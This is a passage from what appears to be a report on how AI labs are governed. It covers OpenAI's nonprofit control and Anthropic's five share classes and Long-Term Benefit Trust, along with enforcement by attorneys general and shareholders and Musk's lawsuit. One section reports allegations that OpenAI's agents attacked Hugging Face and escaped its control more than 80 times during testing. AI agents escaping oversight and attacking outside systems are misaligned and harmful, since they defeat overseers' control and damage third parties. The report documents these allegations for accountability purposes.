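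The allegations matter for the Foundation's control even if every contract was a good one. An independent parent could review such deals on behalf of the charity, but the Foundation's board includes Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo, who also sit on the board of the company whose contracts it would have to question. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to have conflict-of-interest policies and an audit committee of independent directors, but the committee's independence depends on how the board defines "independent".

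### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. In June 2026, it announced that it had sent a confidential draft to the SEC. It said that it expected the news to leak and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (*Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC*, 2026). In September, Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" and postponed the listing to 2027, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026).

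Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Companies often rewrite their certificates of incorporation before they list, but OpenAI Group could remove the Class N rights only with the Foundation's approval and after giving California's attorney general 21 days' notice. Not for Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that both these rights and the committee's contract would survive a listing.

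However, selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the stake fell from 26% to 20%, they would need about 83% of the remaining stock to do so, instead of 90%. Many of the new shareholders would be funds that never agreed to OpenAI's earlier promises and bought the shares for a financial return.

A prospectus would also reveal some of what outsiders now have to guess. US securities rules require a company going public to disclose significant transactions with its directors and executives, identify its independent directors, and file its certificate of incorporation and most important contracts. If OpenAI's lawyers decide that the agreement with the Safety and Security Committee is one of those contracts, the public will be able to read what the committee has the right to approve.

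## How Anthropic's trust and founders share control

At OpenAI, the Foundation chooses the company's whole board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's seven co-founders share that power. The trust elects part of the board through its Class T share. The founders hold just over half of the votes for the remaining seats through a Class F share that Anthropic created for its stock-market listing.

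The terms became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a registration statement with the SEC. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later, and trading on Nasdaq began on 19 November. Just before the sale, DT Next reported that Anthropic expected to sell about $65 billion of stock. The expected valuation, above $1.4 trillion, was about 30 times that of Veeva Systems, the next most valuable listed PBC. Investment managers had spent months calling Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, for an insider's view of the business, but few asked about its governance.

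### Five classes of stock

A company can attach different rights to different classes of stock. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The table draws on Anthropic's prospectus and thezvi's close reading of it.

| Class | Main holders | Votes on | Economic rights |
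|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | General shareholder matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's control; one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | The same general matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
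| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

Some of Anthropic's largest investors cannot vote as shareholders because they hold Class N stock, which gains a vote only when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public-benefit fund, which will hold Class N stock and so will not vote either. Non-voting stock makes it harder for a few big investors to act together against the trustees, which critics once worried could happen.

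A business partner can still pressure Anthropic through its contracts. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, but the cap doesn't limit how much Anthropic depends on Amazon's computers.

Class E is the most unusual of the five classes. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic allots Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock that employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged a lot therefore gets far more of these votes than one who has pledged nothing, though neither gets any extra money from the Class E stock.

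Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's structure with those of the companies run by Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and with that of the New York Times. Zuckerberg and Musk have extra votes, much as Anthropic's founders do. The newspaper is the better comparison for the trust, because its controlling family elects most of the directors through a separate class of stock. But the family also owns part of the business, whereas Anthropic's trustees receive nothing from their share and cannot sell it.

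### The trustees

The trust is designed for five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, is also a member. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees may not own Anthropic stock.

Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. The founders helped select the first trustees, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

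The effect of the founders' influence over the first appointments should fade as new trustees replace the original ones. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and one of the original five trustees, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. His appointment suggests that the labs draw on a small circle of people for these roles, so new trustees may not differ much from those they replace.

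The trustees have fairly limited rights to information. Under the original design, which Morley and colleagues helped to draft, they receive notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. They can advise the company but do not set its strategy or run it day to day, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. For matters smaller than a merger, their best source of information is probably the directors they elect.

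Those directors see the company more closely than the trustees do. KSL reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a White House official in the first Trump administration. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. A trustee who wanted to know whether a new model was dangerous would do well to ask these three first, but they owe their duties to Anthropic and are not the trust's agents.

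### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would gain seats over time and as the company raised money, and would elect a majority of the board within four years. Investors from Series C onwards got their own director, so that the board would also hear from people with money at stake.

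Time reported in 2024 that the trust could initially elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and that this would rise to two in July of that year and three in November. On that schedule, the trustees gained the right to choose a majority of the board well before the four years were up.

The trustees were slow to use their power to appoint directors. They appointed Hastings in May 2025, six months after their right to a third seat was due to begin. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board, which by then had seven members, only when the trustees appointed Narasimhan in 2026. Anthropic had promised a board majority chosen by disinterested people, but for more than a year the trust had the legal right to choose that majority and had not done so.

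A slow search may reflect care rather than weakness, since directors with the right experience and no awkward ties to the company are hard to find, and a bad appointment could do more harm than an empty seat. But the delay fits poorly with Anthropic's reason for giving the trust more seats over time. The company expected its effects on outsiders to grow as it matured, and they were growing quickly in 2025.

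Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes Shah as saying that the trust picked Hastings for his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's challenges to society. Hastings had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft and had just given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. He knows how to run a technology company but does not specialize in how AI systems might go wrong. Narasimhan's background is a little closer to the trust's concerns, because drug companies must test their products at length before selling them.

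### The founders' share

Successive funding rounds had left each founder with slightly less than 2% of the company. If the founders had held only ordinary shares, outside investors could have outvoted them by voting together.

The Class F share keeps the founders' voting power from being diluted, however much stock Anthropic sells. It has no fixed number of votes and always carries 50.1% of the total on general shareholder matters. If Class A shareholders had 1,000 votes in total, the Class F share would carry about 1,004. If Anthropic then issued Class A shares with another 1,000 votes, the Class F share would carry about 2,008.

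The share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each member has one vote on how to use it, and a majority usually decides, though some decisions need more. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct just over half of the shareholder vote. Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder, is not a member. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they could not change the outcome of an election "regardless of how they vote."

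The founders may also vote their own Class A shares separately. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 246 million shares for each founder at the end of September 2026, including some stock options and other rights. Dario Amodei's total is the largest, partly because it includes shares he votes for others. Rijo reports that Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, their Class F share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders, provided enough of them take part. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a merger. If Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favor, the Class F share splits in the same proportions and the merger passes by the same margin. Public investors, who are powerless while the founders agree, would then decide the matter, and the founders would influence the result only through their own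 Class A stock.

Anthropic presents the founders as stewards of its mission, but it also has a defensive reason for the new share. According to UA.News, the company told investors that its structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted takeover or remove directors by shareholder vote. Anthropic has long worried about advanced AI falling into the wrong hands, and a rich buyer could otherwise get its models by buying the company.

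The Straits Times contrasts Founder LLC with SpaceX, where Elon Musk dominates the vote. Spreading power over seven people gives some protection against one founder's bad judgment, but less against a mistake they all make, since the seven have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group.

### The seventh director

Press accounts disagree about how many directors the trust controls. Stokel-Walker writes that it can appoint and remove four of the seven. La Nación reports that the trust elects three directly, shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the last, whom a board committee must approve.

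The two accounts are consistent because the trust has less power over one Class T director than over the others. Anthropic's prospectus states that Class T directors will be a majority of the board, which means four of seven, and that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them. The exception is the seventh director, whom the trust nominates but cannot appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The trust therefore has full control over three seats and shares control over a fourth.

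| Directors | Who elects or removes them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the vote |
| 1 | The trust, with the consent of the nominating committee |

La Nación reports that the founders are likely to control the committee that can refuse the trust's choice for one of the Class T seats, and Daniela Amodei already sits on it. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has power over the Class T seats, and it used the exemption to put a founder on the committee.

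This changes the labs' argument that directors who answer to people without a financial stake can refuse profitable but dangerous steps. Only three of Anthropic's seven directors now depend solely on people without such a stake. The trustees can still influence a majority of the board, but to form one they need help from a committee that the founders probably control.

### A vote to replace the chief executive

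Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might diverge from those of other shareholders. They might also diverge from one another, for example if the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei as chief executive while all seven founders wanted him to stay.

The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves because only the board chooses the chief executive, as NDTV Profit explains. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them. If the trustees filled their three seats with people who agreed with them, and the founders used the Class F share to fill the three shareholder seats with Amodei's supporters, the seventh director would cast the deciding vote.

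| The seventh director | Votes for a new chief executive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the trustees | 4 to 3 | The board replaces Amodei |
| Agrees with the founders | 3 to 4 | Amodei stays |
| Has left, and the seat is empty | 3 to 3 | Amodei stays |

If the seventh director backs Amodei, the trustees need the nominating committee's consent to remove that director, and the founders have strong reason to withhold it. If the seventh director backs the trustees, the founders can refuse to approve a successor, but they cannot remove the director unless the trust agrees.

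Refusing a successor may not change much in either case. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay in office until someone replaces them, so a dispute over the next nominee would tend to leave the current director in place. But if a seat is empty, the founders could reject one nominee after another, and every tied vote while it stayed empty would keep Amodei in his job.

The trustees would gain little if Amodei stayed out of a vote on his own future. A Delaware board ordinarily acts by a majority of the directors present. With six present, the trustees would still need four votes, and they would have only three without the seventh director.

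The result changes if the founders disagree. If four of them joined the trustees in wanting a new chief executive, they could direct the Class F share to elect shareholder directors who agreed with them, and the seventh director's vote would no longer matter. If Dario and Daniela Amodei vote together, they need only two of the other five founders to prevent this, so Dario's position is safest while he keeps that support, whatever the trustees think of him.

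All of this assumes that directors vote as the people who chose them would like. Directors must use their own judgment, and some might change their minds after hearing the evidence. Appointing a director also takes time, so the trustees would struggle to win a dispute that had to end within days. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to remove them, and "may not be able to remove a majority."

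### How much the trust lost

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told DT Next that the autumn 2026 changes had "watered down" the trust's authority. He pointed to the founder-controlled committee, which can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. But he said the changes did not "fundamentally change the governance of the company."

The qualification is fair in ordinary times, since the trustees never ran the business and still have a large say in who sits on the board. Fried's co-authored work on mission guardians also gives a reason to welcome the change. If the trustees have to win over at least one director acceptable to the founders, they are less likely to start a fight that damages the company and achieves nothing.

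In a serious dispute, though, losing one seat out of four deprives the trustees of a possible majority. If they had fallen out with the founders after Narasimhan's appointment but before the autumn changes, they could in principle have filled four seats and won by four votes to three. Stockholders could have tried to override them, but the nominating committee could not have stopped them. Now the trustees can count on only three votes out of seven, too few to force a decision or block one.

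The founders cannot count on four votes either. Both sides have to accept the seventh director, which probably favors someone moderate and well known to both. In a crisis, that director may decide the outcome, and neither side can easily remove them.

Stopping a launch would be as hard as replacing the chief executive. If management wanted to release a model that the trust's three directors considered dangerous, those directors would need a fourth vote to forbid it. They might not get to vote at all. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to refer such a decision to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has an express power to halt a release.

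Anthropic has said more about why the founders should have a majority of shareholder votes than about why they should have a say over a trust seat. According to KSL, it presents its arrangements as a way to keep the company flexible over the long term if circumstances change. Flexibility is useful in an untested structure, but it hardly justifies giving people with a large financial stake a say over a seat the trustees are meant to fill.

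Large investors have been cautious about judging the arrangement. Glenn Davis, who runs the Council of Institutional Investors, told DT Next that his organization would "wait and see". Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital thought the layered structure might confuse investors but expected them to buy the stock anyway.

### Overriding the trust

According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, founders who lost a vote on the chief executive could still overrule the trust with the employees' support. The employees would vote using their Class E stock, whose voting rights on special matters seem to exist largely for decisions of this kind.

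The 2023 design left this power to a large majority of stockholders. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an earlier version of the company's founding document required both a stockholder vote at a special threshold and approval from at least 75% of the directors to change the trust's rights. On a board of five, 75% means four directors, so any two could have blocked a change. The trust would have been very secure once it had elected three directors.

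The post also identified a gap in that protection. The certificate set the trust's rights as a shareholder, but the unpublished trust agreement governed the trustees, so stockholders might have been able to weaken the trust by changing that agreement instead.

Giving employees a part in the override has some advantages. They know more about the company's models than outside investors do, and some would notice if the founders were using the override to escape scrutiny. They also have a history of caring about safety. DT Next reports that some Anthropic employees have called on the company to slow the training of new models, so the founders could not count on employees' support in a dispute about safety.

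But employees depend on the founders for their jobs, and most of them would lose money if a quarrel drove down the share price. Even those who have pledged stock to charity want it to be worth a lot when the charity receives it. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to get Sam Altman back in 2023, whereas Anthropic's would have a formal vote.

Fried and Reiter wanted investors to have a "kill switch" over mission guardians, which investors might use to dismiss trustees who wasted their money. Anthropic's override resembles this kill switch, and the public has no part in either arrangement. But founders and employees can use Anthropic's override, and they are the people whose work the trust is supposed to check.

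Anthropic's structure is very difficult to change, according to Stokel-Walker, because changing it takes substantial agreement from several parties. That protects the trust from any one of them, but much less if the founders and employees agree, as they probably would if the trustees tried to remove a popular chief executive.

### After the founders leave

Anthropic plans to end the founders' control if fewer than three eligible founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, according to Libnanews. After another 450 days, the company would take back the Class F share without paying for it. The share can also lapse for other reasons, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC.

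As few as three remaining founders would keep the full 50.1% of the vote, and two of them would be a majority. Those two people could then control most shareholder votes at one of the world's most valuable companies, except on decisions that need wider agreement.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors the trust doesn't appoint and decide general shareholder matters themselves. The Class E stock expires at the same time, ending the override by founders and employees. If the trust still holds its Class T share, it will keep its right to appoint directors, and no other holder will have comparable power over the board.

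KSL reports that Anthropic will also divide its directors into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year to a three-year term. Many companies once used such staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors. Many large American companies have since returned to electing every director annually. At Anthropic, the change would mainly slow down public shareholders, provided the trust can still remove its own directors between elections.

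The trust would therefore have the most power after the founders leave. Thezvi expects it to run Anthropic then, although he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also expects the founders to keep control until well after the date by which Anthropic expects the singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. If he and Anthropic are both right about the timing, the trustees will have the most control only after the decisions for which Anthropic created the trust have been made.

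## Who outside the companies can enforce the mission

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can each replace at least some company directors who neglect the mission. But the Foundation's own directors, or Anthropic's trustees, might neglect it too, out of loyalty to management or inattention. Someone else would then have to take them to court, mainly a state attorney general in OpenAI's case, and the company itself or its larger shareholders in Anthropic's.

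### Attorneys general and OpenAI's charity

The Delaware Department of Justice says Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, but California also has authority over it because California's law on supervising charities covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there.

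An attorney general can question a charity and, if the answers are unsatisfactory, ask a court to make its directors follow its purpose, return misused assets or leave the board. In December 2024 a California deputy attorney general reminded OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). He asked what the assets were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them.

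An attorney general's authority under charity law reaches OpenAI's business only indirectly. If OpenAI Group's directors released a model they knew to be dangerous, the attorney general would have to argue that the Foundation's directors broke their own duty by failing to stop or replace the Group's directors. That would be hard to prove, because the mission is broad enough to justify either releasing a model or holding it back.

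### What the California memorandum adds

The California memorandum turns parts of this broad duty into specific promises. A judge would struggle to decide whether OpenAI benefits humanity, but could check whether a second director was serving only the Foundation by the October 2026 deadline.

It is arguable whether OpenAI kept even that promise on time. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano did not join the board until September 2026, so OpenAI missed the deadline if "current" means a director at the time of signing. But Delaware's version has no such wording, and even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the minimum.

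The memorandum also entitles California to regular information. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. When OpenAI has to give 21 days' notice of a major change, the 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts.

The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent, so OpenAI cannot drop its promises after going public. But a future attorney general could agree to relax them, and the memorandum gives the public no say in that. Jesse Fried said it would not surprise him if OpenAI asked for changes because its structure was hurting its valuation in a listing (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

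The memorandum is vaguer about what happens if OpenAI breaks a promise. It sends disputes to a San Francisco court but sets no fines and does not specify what the court should order. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to do what it promised, but the Foundation is the only party on OpenAI's side. To enforce a promise that only OpenAI Group can keep, such as publishing yearly reports, the state might have to make the Foundation use its control over the company.

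California also kept the option of reopening the deal. It agreed not to object to the recapitalization provided OpenAI's information was accurate and omitted nothing material, and it reserved all its rights. In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to revisit the agreement. Its *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026) argued that the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit was producing new evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its mission for profit.

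The coalition could only make requests, but if OpenAI had withheld something important, Bonta could argue that his promise not to object no longer held. Undoing the recapitalization gets harder, though, as more investors buy shares that depend on it.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In February 2026 Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In September he announced a formal investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November.

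The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

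California wants a court to change how OpenAI operates and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for either. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. Even so, an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect it more than the fines.

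The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not its charity law. Bonta may have chosen the easier case, since he can try to show that OpenAI misled the public without proving that the Foundation's directors betrayed its mission. But these laws apply to any business, so he could have brought much the same case against a lab without a charity or a mission.

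Officials elsewhere have taken a similar approach:

- Florida sued in June 2026 under its deceptive-practices law and common law. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.
- A group of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI's treatment of users and their data, as reported by Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.
- Alabama opened a consumer-protection investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).
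- In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The most vigorous public enforcement against OpenAI since the recapitalization therefore has little to do with the company's legal structure. That enforcement may still give the labs' promises more weight, because a state can sue either OpenAI or Anthropic for falsely telling the public that it tests its models safely.

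The lawsuit also casts doubt on how much California learns through the memorandum. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. If California's account is right, the state's right to regular meetings and timely information did not give it a clear view of OpenAI's safety failures.

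### What Musk's lawsuit did and did not decide

Private citizens generally cannot sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. If they could, almost anyone could claim to benefit from a mission as broad as OpenAI's, and a charity could spend heavily defending itself against people who merely disagreed with it. Courts make exceptions for a charity's own directors and sometimes for donors or others with a special interest.

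Musk had a better claim to be an exception than almost anyone. He co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million through an intermediary, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI asked the court to reject four of his claims before trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. In the charitable trust claim, Musk alleged that OpenAI had betrayed the purpose for which it took donations. Unjust enrichment means gaining wealth that in fairness belongs to someone else.

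Musk told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity" (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). He asked for $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the recapitalization (Free Press Journal, *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*).

On 18 May 2026 nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Since he sued in August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. Musk argued that he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to its early workings to know much sooner.

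Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case, explains that the jury's verdict was only advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She formally adopted the verdict on 20 May. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the remaining questions on any claim they found was filed too late, so they never answered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, whether anyone had gained unjustly, or whether Microsoft had helped.

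The verdict settled only that Musk brought these claims too late, not that OpenAI had been faithful to its mission or that the recapitalization was lawful. OpenAI's lawyer called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". He may have been right about Musk's motives, but Musk's claims about the charity could still be correct.

The verdict also does not prevent an attorney general from suing. California was not a party to the case, and Section 12596 of its Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to bring most actions over charitable trusts. Private plaintiffs have less time. Because a charity can drift from its purpose gradually, they may have little harm to point to at first and miss the deadline if they wait until the harm is obvious.

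Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He first needed a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, because his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending. He requested one on 19 May. As of August 2026, the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed an appeal, according to Mondaq.

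In July she also appointed a mediator, so the parties could settle without any court ruling on the mission. The appeal xAI has already filed in the Ninth Circuit is in a separate case, over trade secrets.

### When shareholders can sue

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs, so their shareholders can also sue over the balancing duty that Section 365 of the Delaware Code places on directors.

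Section 366 requires the company to report to shareholders every two years, with facts on how well it met the board's objectives and standards and an assessment of its success. A company can commit itself to an outside standard or certification, but the statute does not require one. Shareholders who suspect that the board has neglected the mission may therefore have to start from the board's own account of its performance.

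Under Section 367, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. The table applies these rules to Anthropic at its expected listing value and to OpenAI Group at its reported valuation from spring 2026.

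| Company | Value | 2% of that value | Stock needed to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, listed | $1.4 trillion | $28 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI Group, not listed | $852 billion | about $17 billion | about $17 billion |
| OpenAI Group, if listed at the same value | $852 billion | about $17 billion | $2 million |

For a company of Anthropic's size, a listing lowers the ownership threshold by a factor of 14,000. Before the listing, probably none of Anthropic's co-founders owned enough stock to meet it alone. Now 200 people with $10,000 of stock each could meet it together. At OpenAI Group, the Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than 2%, but small shareholders will have to wait for a listing.

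A group worried about AI safety could therefore buy $2 million of Anthropic stock to be able to sue. It would have to buy in advance, because shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must usually have owned stock when the company made the disputed decision. It would then have to show that the decision failed even the statute's lenient test.

Even if a suit succeeds, a company can protect directors who had no conflict of interest from paying damages. Unless the company's certificate says otherwise, their failure to balance competing interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on personal liability. Plaintiffs would probably gain more from an order blocking the decision.

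Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so people harmed by Anthropic's technology cannot do so unless they also own enough stock. Many shareholders would rather sue for more profit than for more caution. The *Drakes Landing* plaintiffs, for example, wanted a better price for their company's shares.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust appears unable to bring such a suit either, because its single share falls far short of both tests. The trustees can remove directors they elected, but they apparently cannot ask a court to enforce the balancing duty against the other directors. The OpenAI Foundation could sue because it owns about 26% of OpenAI Group, although most of its directors also sit on the board they would be suing.

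Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke any Delaware corporation's charter if it abuses its powers. In principle this covers Anthropic. But trying to dissolve a company worth more than a trillion dollars over how its directors weighed their mission would be extraordinary.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement

The PBC rules apply to directors, so a suit against Anthropic's trustees would depend on the trust agreement. The trust is not a charity, so attorneys general do not supervise it as they do the OpenAI Foundation. If the trustees filled their seats with friends of the chief executive and never questioned the company's safety decisions, only Anthropic and its larger, long-standing shareholders could enforce the agreement under the original design.

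Anthropic and its shareholders have good reason to sue trustees who are too zealous, since they could lose a great deal of money, but much less reason to sue trustees who are too lax. Anthropic acts through its directors and executives, who are unlikely to sue trustees for being too easy on them. A large shareholder who cared about safety might do so, but the public has no guarantee that such a shareholder exists.

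A court could also appoint an enforcer, though a judge has little reason to do this when the agreement already gives others the right to enforce it. Anthropic could solve the problem itself by naming an enforcer with no stake in the company, such as a public official or an independent safety organization. A state could already sue Anthropic for misleading the public about the trust, but Anthropic could avoid such a suit by describing the trust accurately, even if the trust is weak.

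### An elected attorney general as the public's representative

The attorneys general of California and Delaware give OpenAI some of the accountability that the legitimacy objection requires. Voters elect them, they can demand documents and explanations, and they can ask a court to punish or remove the Foundation's directors. Anthropic's trust has no comparable public supervisor.

Bonta has also shown that he will act against a company his state depends on, by suing OpenAI about a year after signing the memorandum. AI attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

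His successors may be more reluctant, because an official who wants to keep a company in the state has less reason to threaten it. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs, offices and tax payments in California. Bonta's announcement of the deal, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), lists OpenAI's promise to stay in the state alongside its commitments on safety.

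Both officials also answer to only a small part of the public they are supposed to protect. Delaware's attorney general represents "all of humanity" in law but is elected by voters in a state of about a million people, so someone in Brazil or Kenya has no vote if the attorney general lets OpenAI neglect its mission.

State attorneys general also have limited resources. The complaint against OpenAI names eight state lawyers besides Bonta, a respectable team for a lawsuit but a small one for following a frontier lab's research. Under the memorandum, OpenAI has to pay for California's outside experts only when they review a major change that requires notice, such as a change of control. The state would have to pay for any experts who monitor OpenAI's models day to day.

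Charity law also allows an attorney general to enforce only the purpose a charity has adopted, not one the public would prefer. If OpenAI's directors sincerely believed that humanity would benefit from a technology most people wanted banned, an attorney general would struggle to show that they had broken their duty.

The gap is widest on military power. The memorandum does not mention military contracts, and the federal government decides which weapons to buy and how to use them. An attorney general could argue that a particular contract went against the charity's mission, but has no general authority over what OpenAI supplies to the armed forces, and still less over Anthropic. In September 2026 Bonta joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers, evidently because they did not think the states' existing powers were enough (California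 Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

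## Whether OpenAI's nonprofit control held under commercial pressure

Attorneys general matter most when a charity's directors fail to protect its mission. Since 2019, the directors of OpenAI's charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, have repeatedly had to weigh that mission against the company's need for money. The charity has kept the legal right to choose who runs the business, but it has given up much else, and in 2024 its board proposed giving up that right too.

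### 2019: investors with a limit on their profits

In 2019 the charity controlled everything OpenAI had built and could have refused outside investors. But it wanted more computing power than donations would pay for, so it created a capped-profit company that could take investors' money while the charity's board kept control. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. If a $1 billion stake grew to be worth $300 billion, the investor would collect $100 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $200 billion, which the investor would have kept without the cap.

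The cap on investors' returns would not have affected an investor whose stake grew fiftyfold. It mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that hardly any company has reached, which OpenAI expected AGI to bring. The cap was therefore mainly a promise that most of the wealth from AGI would go to the charity. *Not for Private Gain* adds that the cap limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful.

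OpenAI said later investors' returns would be capped at lower multiples. According to press reports from 2023, however, it also agreed to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years and grows about sixfold in ten.

The charity did well in this first test. It sold a share of future profits but kept the largest gains for itself and gave investors no say over its board.

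### November 2023: the board dismisses Altman

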